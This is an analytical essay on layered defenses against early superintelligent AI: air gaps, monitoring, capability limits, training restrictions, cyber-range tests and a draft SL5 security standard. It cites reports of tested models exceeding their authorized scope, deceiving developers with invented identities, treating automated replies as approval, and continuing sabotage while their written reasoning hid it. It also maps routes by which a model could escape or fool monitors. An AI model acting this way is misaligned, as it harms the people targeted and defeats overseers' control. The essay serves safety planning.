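# Defense in depth for early superintelligence: air gaps, monitoring, capability limits and training restrictions

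## What the 2024 essays proposed

Defense in depth means using several safeguards in succession, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The idea began in military strategy and spread to hazardous industries. In a nuclear power station, the ceramic fuel traps most of the radioactive material, and it is sealed in metal tubes inside a steel vessel inside a concrete building. If a tube cracks, the vessel and the building can still contain the leak. Computer security follows the same reasoning. A hospital puts a firewall around its network, asks staff for a password and a second proof of identity, encrypts patient files and logs who opens them, because it assumes that someone will eventually get past any one of these safeguards.

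Each safeguard is a layer. Adding layers helps less than it seems to when a single cause can defeat several of them at once, which is called a common-cause failure. For example, a flood can disable both a reactor's main pumps and its backup generators. A thief with the system administrator's password can get through the firewall, read the files and wipe the log.

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) proposed defense in depth against AI systems smarter than the people supervising them. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control such systems, until the company dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he denies (IBTimes UK, *Who Is Leopold Aschenbrenner?*). The essays came out that June and run to 165 pages, and he then turned them into a hedge fund's investment thesis (Fortune, 2025). Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's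 "Situational Awareness"*, warned that he relied on "lots of speculation and projection". Aschenbrenner himself says he drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

### The forecast

The proposal responds to a forecast that Aschenbrenner builds in two steps. First, in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he extends past trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, each of which had grown roughly threefold a year. He adds the gains from removing simple handicaps, such as by giving a chatbot tools and letting it work as an agent, and concludes that it is "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI at about that level, able to work alongside human experts as a colleague.

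*II. From AGI to Superintelligence* considers what would happen if a company set many copies of such a model to work on AI research. It estimates that tens of millions of graphics processors would generate about a trillion tokens (word fragments) an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour, so this output would match that of nearly 200 million people. Reserving half the processors for experiments would still leave the equivalent of about 100 million researchers working day and night. If they sped up algorithmic progress tenfold, they would make a decade of gains, or five orders of magnitude, in a year or less. The essay compares this to the jump from GPT-2, which it likens to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which it likens to a smart high-school student, but starting from expert level.

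Aschenbrenner concedes that the need to run experiments would slow the automated researchers, since adding researchers does not add machines. He finds James Bradbury's version of this objection the most compelling. Bradbury, a friend of his, pointed out that academic machine learning already has tens of thousands of researchers, who contribute little to progress at the leading companies, probably because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner answers that many of these academics work on other problems, without the companies' unpublished knowledge, and that automated researchers would only have to use the available computing power ten times as well. The factor of ten is a judgement, based partly on colleagues' agreement that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well could cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of three to ten. He also describes a slower course, in which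 the last, hardest-to-automate parts of a researcher's job delay the tenfold pace until 2028 or 2029. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the whole case for imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

Aschenbrenner expects abilities to grow unevenly, which matters a great deal for the defenses. By the time a model matches a human researcher at its weakest skill, it will be far better than any human at others, such as coding. The first dangerous systems would therefore be early superintelligence, better than experts in many fields but not in all. Systems far beyond human understanding would come later. He compares supervising the early kind to a bright high-school student supervising someone with a doctorate, and supervising the later kind to a first grader doing the same.

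### Why he expects alignment to fail at times

Aschenbrenner uses "alignment" to mean the ability to steer an AI system and make it keep to basic limits such as "don't lie" or "follow the law". In 2024, developers did this mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's behavior and training makes the well-rated behavior more common. The method works as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. Aschenbrenner's example is a model that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. A human rater could not tell whether the code contains a backdoor (a secret way in for an attacker), so the ratings could not be used to train the model not to write one.

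Other kinds of training can make a model behave worse. He imagines a company that trains a model by trial and error to run a business and make money. Because lying and fraud sometimes make money, training would strengthen them along with every other successful habit unless somebody noticed and penalized them, and by then the people in charge would have trouble noticing.

This problem is worse if AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in less than a year, because developers then have little time to find a failure, understand it and fix the method before the next model arrives. Over the same months, the possible consequences of a failure grow from a chatbot using a bad word to a system breaking into military networks, so the first serious failure anyone sees could already be a catastrophe.

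Aschenbrenner is nevertheless optimistic about the technical problem. He thinks a mixture of methods has a reasonable chance of aligning early superintelligence. These include AI assistants that point human reviewers to suspicious lines of code, and tools that read a model's internal state. Developers would then use the aligned systems to help align their successors. He acknowledges that people would be relying on a system's research into honesty before they were sure the system itself was honest. He calls the safeguards meant to keep an alignment failure in this period from becoming a catastrophe "superdefense".

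### The four measures

The proposal takes up only a few hundred words of *IIIc. Superalignment*. Aschenbrenner lists security, monitoring, "targeted capability limitations" and "targeted training method restrictions", and adds that a lot more is probably possible.

The proposed security measures mostly isolate the model. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and whoever has the file can run the model. A spy might steal it. A model with enough access might also copy its own weights out of the data center, which is called self-exfiltration, and its developer's other safeguards would not reach a copy running on rented servers elsewhere. Aschenbrenner therefore wants developers to keep these models on computers with an air gap, a physical separation from every outside network. He calls this only the beginning, and also wants encryption built into the hardware and a rule that several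 people must approve sensitive steps, because a model might fool or persuade one employee into helping it escape. The security chapter of *Situational Awareness* has a much longer list of demands, up to the standard of a military base. There he also argues explicitly for defense in depth, because attackers regularly find ways around hardware encryption and nobody should rely on it alone.

An air gap does not stop a model from misbehaving inside the cluster, for example by sabotaging the research it is supposed to do. He therefore proposes monitors, which are systems, usually other AI models, that read what a model does and flag or stop harmful actions. He expects millions of copies to be at work at once, too many for human staff to monitor. The monitors would cover the models' outputs, the code they write, server and network activity, and their conversations with staff, and would also catch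 a rogue employee who misused the models. They would also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, because a model that means to hide a backdoor in a program may first write down where to put it.

Aschenbrenner proposes using less powerful models, which developers have better reason to trust, to monitor more powerful ones. He thinks monitoring may need as much computing power as the work it covers, which would halve the useful output of a cluster of fixed size. The passage does not quantify the burden of any other measure.

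A capability limit is a deliberate gap in a model's knowledge or abilities. Aschenbrenner's central example is biology and chemistry. Developers could remove everything on both subjects from the training data or use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge a model already has. A hostile model that got past the other layers would then lack one known route to mass harm, biological or chemical weapons. A model limited this way would also be of little use for medicine, a drawback he does not discuss there.

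The training restrictions act earlier than the other defenses, by shaping a model's goals. Imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy examples, seems relatively safe to Aschenbrenner because he finds it hard to see how it would produce dangerous long-term goals. He is more worried about outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the result it reaches, regardless of how it got there. An agent rewarded when a program passes every test may learn to write better programs or to tamper with the tests. He would delay this kind of training on long tasks for as long as possible. He would try to keep chains of thought readable and faithful to the model's reasoning, and he would not let developers train a model against their own monitors.

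Monitoring depends on that last training rule. If developers reward a model whenever the monitor raises no alarm, the model can earn the reward by behaving well or by hiding its misbehavior better, and the training rewards both equally. Breaking the rule could therefore make the monitor unreliable, and the developers might not find out. Aschenbrenner wants developers to write such rules down in advance and drop them only if absolutely necessary.

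### What he does not claim

Aschenbrenner presents the four measures as a margin for error, not permanent containment, because he thinks a true superintelligence could probably get around almost any security scheme. He says developers should use that margin to reach very high confidence in their alignment techniques, and should relax the measures, for instance by running a system outside the air gap, only as that confidence grows.

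He thinks developers will probably have to move these systems into less controlled settings fairly quickly, especially for military uses. As a compromise, he suggests using the superintelligence only for research in isolation and deploying only the more limited technologies it invents. In June 2024 he thought the AI companies were not on track for any of these measures, and he was unsure anyone would notice if a model copied itself out of their systems.

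The passage contains no test for "confidence", and elsewhere in the chapter he describes the science of measuring alignment as still in its infancy. Other industries make this sort of judgement using a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, the operator of an offshore oil platform might have to show a regulator why the crew would survive a gas leak. In a safety case for AI, a developer might have to show why a particular model, with a specific air gap and set of monitors, is safe enough to write code for its successor.

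### Older plans for confining an AI

Most of these ideas were at least ten years old. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the control of a powerful AI into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, lists his capability control methods. "Boxing" reduces contact between the AI and the outside world. "Stunting" limits its abilities or its information, although Bostrom warned that a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little. "Tripwires" are tests, run without the AI's knowledge, that shut it down if it crosses some boundary. He also considered incentives that would make cooperation the AI's best choice. Aschenbrenner's air gap is a form of boxing, his gap in biology is a form of stunting, and his monitors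 partly serve as tripwires. His training restrictions fit better under motivation selection. The notes also cite other work on confinement, by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues on "oracle" AI, a system that only answers questions, and by Roman Yampolskiy on "leakproofing".

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called such controls temporary before Aschenbrenner did. Chapter 12 starts from the premise that nobody can restrain a superintelligence forever, so people will eventually have to give it acceptable values. John Danaher's summary of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies stresses Bostrom's point that the controls have to be in place before the AI becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to impose them afterwards.

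The reading-group notes also contain an objection that applies to superdefense, which is that boxing, stunting and tripwires only delay the problem. While a careful developer keeps its AI in a box, a careless one may release something stronger. A partial reply in the notes is that a confined AI might still help people reach a more stable situation. Aschenbrenner's plan is a version of that reply, in which the confined AI helps by doing alignment research.

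Aschenbrenner added a date and a duration. Bostrom wrote about an AI of unknown design at an unknown time, whereas Aschenbrenner wrote about descendants of existing language models, with weights to guard and chains of thought to read, and about a period of perhaps a year before the end of the decade. The duration probably matters more than the date. If AGI comes five years late, developers have longer to build the defenses. If the transition from AGI to vastly superhuman systems takes ten years instead of one, they would have to keep half the cluster on monitoring and hold off on the most profitable training methods for all that time, while competitors might do neither. But a slow transition would also give them time to learn from small failures before large ones, which Aschenbrenner fears they will not have.

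## What the defenses must withstand

The abilities of early superintelligence would be uneven, so a defender has to plan for its strongest skills, any one of which may be enough to get past the defenses. In the *Superalignment* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner guesses that planning and coordination might lag behind mathematics and coding. A model that is poor at planning but better than any human at finding software flaws could still break out of a badly secured cluster.

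The cluster would run millions of copies of the model. If one attempt in 10,000 gets past a barrier, a million copies that each try once would get past it about 100 times. The real odds are less simple, since the copies tend to miss the same things and the first failures should alert the defenders. Still, a barrier that looks almost perfect against one copy may be weak against a full cluster. The copies would also work so fast that people would have little time to debate and decide what to do.

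The four layers are a defense against early superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner expects to resemble the models of 2024 in design. He thinks it may well still reason in English that people can read. He is almost certain that later, vastly superhuman systems will reason in internal states that nobody can read, so people would depend on whatever the systems reported.

### What models could do by December 2026

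Much of the public evidence on AI abilities that matter for containment comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI tests models by having them attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from a first look around a company's network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

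*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also became the first model to finish a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The jump between two versions of one model matters for safety cases because the model tested in spring may be weaker than the one in the cluster by summer.

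Both ranges were easy targets because AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, nobody defended it, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that models can complete reliably (four times out of five), measured by the time an expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its estimate the previous November. At the faster rate, the length would grow about sixfold in the year a company might spend building a secure cluster. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and completed the longest tasks so often that AISI could no longer measure their limits well. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and could not tell whether the two models marked a new trend.

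In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability, as Gooding reported in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in protected systems and write working attacks on them without a person directing each step. Finance.ua's Russian-language article *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without safeguards, Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench test, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, and 42.4% on the harder ExploitGym, compared with Sol's 30.3%. In another exercise, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

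AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, more closely resembles a network that an AI developer might have to defend. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on each machine that looks for attacks. The models began without a login and had to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research network. Unlike The Last Ones, the range had no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

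On December 1, 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two models had solved the Zero Energy simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth, as Mathur explained in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The successful models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

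GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an attack that began when staff left for the night could finish before they returned.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several limits of the result. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. An error in the range's router let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so they did not have to break into its outer computers first. AISI had also switched off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored credentials, because they worked badly in the simulation. Most importantly, no security team, human or AI, was watching. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the UK's National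 Cyber Security Centre that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or that it could evade a capable security team.

Two unusual features of the range make it more relevant to superdefense. Unlike most companies, Zero Energy did not use cloud services for logins and security, but an air-gapped cluster could not use outside cloud services either. The models also started with inside access, which AISI had not intended, but a misaligned model in a cluster would have that access from the start. Zero Energy is therefore a rough test of a secured network without the monitoring layer, and the two newest models defeated the network in every completed run.

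### Attacks that nobody requested

In all of these tests AISI told the models to attack. Superdefense also has to deal with a model that attacks something it was told to leave alone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) looked for this behavior in a pre-release version of Astra. Other language models simulated the entire scenario, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system. AISI asked Astra only to complete a security evaluation, and switched off the classifiers, separate filters that normally block harmful hacking, to see what the model would attempt without them.

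OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local machines were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

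The model often asked for permission first. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requiring the model to ask before acting gives little protection if no person reads its requests.

AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of these results, since a model that suspects its surroundings are fake may behave differently. Similar behavior outside a simulation is plausible, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models hacked real organizations during testing, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

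Astra did better in OpenAI's own tests. In one test, which OpenAI designed after such an incident, Astra never went beyond its permitted target, while GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards did so in 48% of cases. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. Both sets of results can be correct, since the scenarios differed. But a clean record in one scenario is weak evidence about behavior in another, so designers of defenses against alignment failure should plan for the higher rate.

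### The distance to early superintelligence

The Astra models seem close to the system Aschenbrenner described in their ability to attack computer networks, and they may match it on some tasks. They found routes through a professionally reviewed network that its builders had not intended, and the slower of the two, GPT-6 Astra, took a median of less than two days. But Astra failed more than half of ExploitGym, and nobody has published a test of these models against an alert security team guarding an AI cluster.

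AISI's results come from separate runs, whereas a cluster would hold millions of copies that might cooperate. The models were also pursuing goals that testers had given them, even when they broke the rules. Aschenbrenner fears systems with long-term goals of their own, which might behave well for months while waiting for an opportunity. A 15-hour test cannot reveal much about that. None of these measurements is direct evidence about vastly superhuman systems.

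### Six routes to harm

A model could copy its weights out of the cluster, or stay inside and attack other people's computers, but either would require a way to send data out.

A model can commit sabotage without escaping the cluster. Aschenbrenner's examples of alignment failure include an automated researcher that falsifies an experimental result. Such a model might report that a weak alignment method works, or tamper with the data used to train its successor, and the developer would then take the flawed method or data out of the cluster voluntarily. Sabotage would also spoil the alignment research for which the developer took the risk of running the model.

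A model might instead persuade an employee to help it, perhaps by claiming that a file transfer is routine or that the company is mistreating it. Astra's fake identities show that a model may try deception without being asked to, although in that test other language models played the people it deceived.

The last two routes start with people, and would remain open even if the model were perfectly aligned. An insider could direct the model to do something the company has forbidden, such as planning a cyberattack. An insider or a foreign state could also steal the weights. Aschenbrenner's security chapter lists past attacks by intelligence agencies and less advanced attackers, including breaking into an air-gapped atomic weapons program and compromising computer hardware before its delivery. He also worries about theft of the methods for building a model. Thousands of people at the AI companies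 knew these methods in 2024, and an air gap cannot stop employees from sharing what they remember.

### Which layers cover which routes

The table applies the four layers, as Aschenbrenner describes them, to early superintelligence. "Blocks" means a layer can prevent the harm when it works as intended. "Detects" means it can raise an alarm in time for someone, or an automatic shutdown, to act. Training restrictions do neither, but they may produce a model less likely to attempt the harm. Isolation here includes his rule that several people must approve sensitive steps.

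| Route to harm | Isolation | Monitoring | Capability limits | Training restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies its weights out | Blocks | Detects | Nothing | Fewer attempts |
| Model attacks outside computers | Blocks | Detects | Nothing | Fewer attempts |
| Model corrupts research or its successor | Nothing | Detects | Nothing | Fewer attempts |
| Model persuades a person to help | Blocks, if a second person must approve | Detects | Nothing | Fewer attempts |
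| Insider misuses the model | Blocks, if a second person must approve | Detects | Blocks requests in the removed field | Nothing |
| Insider or state steals the weights | Blocks | Detects, until the weights leave | Nothing | Nothing |

The column for capability limits is almost empty because withholding knowledge of biology and chemistry, Aschenbrenner's main example, only limits the damage a model can do after it leaves its cluster. Withholding knowledge of hacking would help against more of the routes, but developers could hardly do that with a model used mainly to write software.

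These defenses protect least against sabotage. The air gap doesn't help, because the model can do sabotage without leaving, and keeping it ignorant of biology doesn't help either. Training restrictions may help, but Aschenbrenner himself expects developers to give them up eventually, and nobody can easily check whether they worked. If the model does attempt sabotage, monitoring is the only defense left, and the monitor must detect a subtly false result in work that its human supervisors may not understand.

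*UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, a secondhand account by Clauday, reports that when models were tested on whether they would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases and other models in 0 to 4%. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning did not match its actions, so a monitor that read only the reasoning could have missed the sabotage. The true rates might be higher, because the models may have recognized the test.

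Preventing theft depends mainly on isolation. Monitors inside the cluster might detect a large file being moved, but once it is gone, the thief can run the model without them and train it further using methods the developer had ruled out. Preventing insider misuse depends mainly on monitoring wherever one person can use the model without a second person's approval. Monitoring also fails if the insider is senior enough to switch it off.

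Counting layers can therefore be misleading. Suppose each layer stops nine attempts in ten. If four such layers covered a route and failed independently, one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. On a route with a single working layer, one in ten would. A developer could add a second air gap at great expense without reducing the odds of sabotage.

Sabotage can also open the other routes. Aschenbrenner wants automated researchers to help improve the cluster's security, which makes sense if they are better at it than people. But a misaligned model with that job could leave a flaw in the encryption or in the next monitor's code, then use it months later to copy itself out of the cluster.

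For a vastly superhuman system, most entries in the table would drop toward "nothing". Monitors could not follow reasoning that never appears in words, and human reviewers could not judge the research. The system might persuade the second person asked to approve a step as easily as the first.

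## Cutting the cluster off from the outside world

Isolation closes or narrows the paths by which data could leave the cluster. People use "air-gapped" for at least three arrangements, which differ greatly in strength.

Data enters or leaves a truly air-gapped cluster only when a person carries it on a disk. A wrong setting cannot put the cluster online, because there is no connection to switch on.

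A filtered network has an outside connection, with rules about what may pass through it. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* relays a Financial Times report on measures OpenAI took in 2025, including a "deny-by-default" rule under which the company's computers could use only approved outside connections. A network on which staff can apply for a connection is filtered, despite the word "Airgapped" in the headline. The strictest filter is a data diode, a device that physically allows data to travel in only one direction.

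A sandbox is a restricted environment, usually a virtual computer, on a machine that may itself be online. Only software keeps the model inside. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a test in which an OpenAI model had to fetch a line of text from a program that had failed to start because of a bug. The model searched the network for the reason, found a flaw in the machine it was running on, and used that flaw to leave the test environment and get the text. A sandbox can also be accidentally open from the start. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests its models, ran exercises that were meant to be isolated from the internet but stayed connected because of a misconfiguration.

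### What state-proof security takes

In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner lists what he thinks would keep a model's weights from a determined foreign state. Besides the air gap and hardware encryption, he wants:

- data centers guarded like the most secure military bases;
- close scrutiny of everyone who supplies the hardware;
- researchers working only in SCIFs, the sealed rooms in which US officials handle secret intelligence;
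- extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, who would know only what their own work required and would have less freedom to leave;
- approval by several people before any code runs;
- strict limits on outside software and services;
- continual practice attacks by the National Security Agency (NSA) or a similar body.

He wants the same protection for inference clusters, which run finished models, as for the clusters that train them. Inference clusters will probably be larger, so companies will be under great pressure to run their automated researchers there.

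Aschenbrenner doubts that a company could do all this alone. An unnamed security specialist told him that even after a private crash program, China could probably still take the weights if that were its top priority. The specialist said that getting the probability down to single digits would more or less require a government project.

For a fuller account he refers readers to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the source of the security scale that the industry now uses. RAND, an American research organization, interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs. SL2 stops professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 stops most routine operations by the leading intelligence agencies, and SL5 could plausibly stop most of those agencies'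 top-priority operations. Such an operation has resources comparable to 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

The scale measures protection against theft of the weights, which is all RAND set out to study. A company could reach SL5 and still have a model inside that falsifies its research. Even for theft, RAND's attacker categories describe human organizations, and nobody knows where millions of copies of a hacking model would fall.

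### How far the companies have to go

Perrigo's article in TIME covers a 2025 report by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. They spent a year on the report and visited a large company's data center with former special forces members who specialize in cyberespionage. They concluded that every leading AI data center was vulnerable to Chinese spying, probably including those still under construction. Their sources told them of one data center where attackers had stolen intellectual property, and of another where an attack on a single component would have shut the site for months if it had succeeded. The report also describes an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year.

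The public version omits the details of these attacks, so outsiders cannot check them. OpenAI said the claims about its own security seemed outdated. Attacks that shut down a data center are also a separate problem from containment, because cutting the power does not let a model escape. The finding that companies may be unable to retrofit dozens of sites to the necessary standard matters more for superdefense. If they can't, a company that waits until it has a dangerous model may have no secure site for it.

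In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She based this on her dealings with the companies, which do not publish their levels. More than a year later, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) listed 262 controls for SL3 and estimated that a company could put them in place within six to 12 months. So RAND still saw a need for guidance on stopping criminals and insiders in the same month that OpenAI was preparing a model able to find unknown flaws in protected systems.

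Governments have not made any of this compulsory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published draft guidance on AI data centers in 2026 and took comments until September 25, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The guidance is voluntary, though earlier guidance from the institute has often been included in government contracts.

### Building the isolation

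The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of the public designs discussed here. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 and led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, which brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The draft describes two networks, one inside the other. Staff and AI research agents work on the outer network, which is air-gapped. Inside it are "weight enclaves", much smaller zones containing the machines that hold the weights.

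**Physical separation.** Every machine with a network path to the weights is in a room with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, and normally no windows. Shielding stops anyone outside from picking up radio signals from the equipment, and a separate power supply stops them from learning anything through the power line. Staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors and may not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Guards have five minutes to respond to an alarm if protected material is out in the open and 15 if it is locked away.

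A research cluster still needs new data and software. These arrive in a physically separate staging area, where automatic checks scan them for material meant to corrupt a model, such as training examples that plant a backdoor. People then review what the checks flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such material when a skilled attacker has prepared it. An air gap therefore does not stop an outsider from getting instructions to the model if the company carries them in with the training data.

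Stricter rules apply at the edge of a weight enclave. Engineers must test and cryptographically sign all code before it enters, and nobody may write programs interactively inside. Experiments designed by the model run in a confined environment on the outer network, away from the weights. Hardware caps the speed of the link that carries results out of the enclave, so an attacker who takes over the software cannot raise the limit.

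An isolated cluster also has to run its own services for checking passwords and collecting performance logs. Many companies use outside services for this, and each one is a possible way out. If the security team wants to read the logs somewhere else, a data diode can carry them out and prevent commands from coming back. But data would still flow out, so that link would need a speed limit too.

Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, although code and results cross their boundaries over a controlled connection. By the strict definition, the air gap is around the outer network, which may also extend to other cities over encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose it. The task force does not know whether this double encryption would stop a leading intelligence agency. If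 it would not, companies would have to move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centers.

**Encryption in hardware.** A running model takes in and produces text, and normally cannot access the file that holds its own weights. To copy itself, it would have to take over a machine that can read the file, or get a person to copy it. Thiergart and colleagues want the weights to stay encrypted everywhere except inside the AI chips, so that a model that took over the host server would find only scrambled data. Current chips do not meet this standard. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection still depends partly on the server's main processor, and chipmakers do not promise protection from someone with physical access. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data. Chip features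 take years to develop, so a company that wants them by 2028 has to negotiate with manufacturers well before then.

**Approval by several people.** Sensitive commands, especially those involving the weights or their encryption keys, require approval from two authorized people. Software can enforce this by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. The rule works best against a single corrupt or careless employee. The second approval adds little if both people rely on a model's convincing explanation of why a transfer is routine, so the second person needs some other way to check the request.

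**Vetted staff.** The task force sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. The lowest requires basic background checks, while the highest involves interviews with the employee and their references, intensive monitoring, and restrictions that continue after the employee leaves. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least two of them must be present.

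Private vetting is one of the weaker parts of the design because a company lacks a government's legal powers. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor employees. Government clearance would be hard to use instead, since Thiergart considers the process too slow for the industry and many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is still at version 0.1, which the task force published in March 2026. A June update contains 43 controls, which cover only the facilities, hardware and workforce that take years to prepare. The draft treats misaligned models as a kind of insider threat but has no measures specific to them. The task force expects defenses against foreign states to also protect against much of what a misaligned model could do, which is reasonable for theft of the weights but less so for sabotage.

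The SL5 task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Six months is a long time if AI goes from AGI to vastly superhuman in less than a year, as Aschenbrenner expects. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national effort to get there sooner.

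### How long the weights would take to leave

The speed cap on an enclave relies on the weights being too large to send out quickly. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), stored at one byte each, would be a file of 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit (a million bits) a second, the file would take about 93 days to leave. At 1 kilobit a second, it would take about 254 years. The table compares these speeds with a fast data center link of 10 gigabits a second, and shows how long a message of 1,000 characters would take at each speed.

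| Speed of the outgoing link | One trillion parameters | A 1,000-character message |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 0.008 seconds |
| 1 kilobit a second | 254 years | 8 seconds |

A thief could halve these times by accepting a slightly worse copy, with each parameter compressed to half a byte. If ten enclaves held the same model and each had its own 1-megabit link, copies of the model working together could each send a tenth of the file and finish in about nine days, so the company has to limit the total from all its links. A model could still be well worth stealing after 93 days, so a 1-megabit cap only delays the theft unless somebody notices the traffic in that time. Thiergart and colleagues leave each company to choose its own limit according to the size of the model and the attackers it expects.

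They also explicitly assume that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. This may be false for the cluster Aschenbrenner imagines, which produces a trillion tokens an hour. At roughly four bytes a token, that is 4 terabytes an hour, four times the size of the weights in this example. A link fast enough to carry that output could also carry the weights out in 15 minutes. A 1-megabit-per-second link would carry only about one token in 9,000.

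Most of the model's work would therefore have to stay inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest summarizing results before they leave, or having the powerful model send out only experiment plans for weaker models to carry out. They also suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. Monitors that depend on that reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave too.

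A speed cap does nothing about the last column of the table. Even at 1 kilobit a second, a model could send an accomplice a password or a set of instructions in a few seconds. Research methods could leak just as quickly, since Thiergart points out that they may amount to a couple of lines of code. The company also wants some of the model's output to leave the cluster, and the model could hide a harmful message in a research report that two people have read and approved.

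The cap also doesn't limit what staff can carry out. A disk that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket, so an employee who had been persuaded to help could take out in one evening what would take 254 years to send over the slow link. The only safeguards against this would be the searches, paired staff and split keys.

### OpenAI's offline training environment

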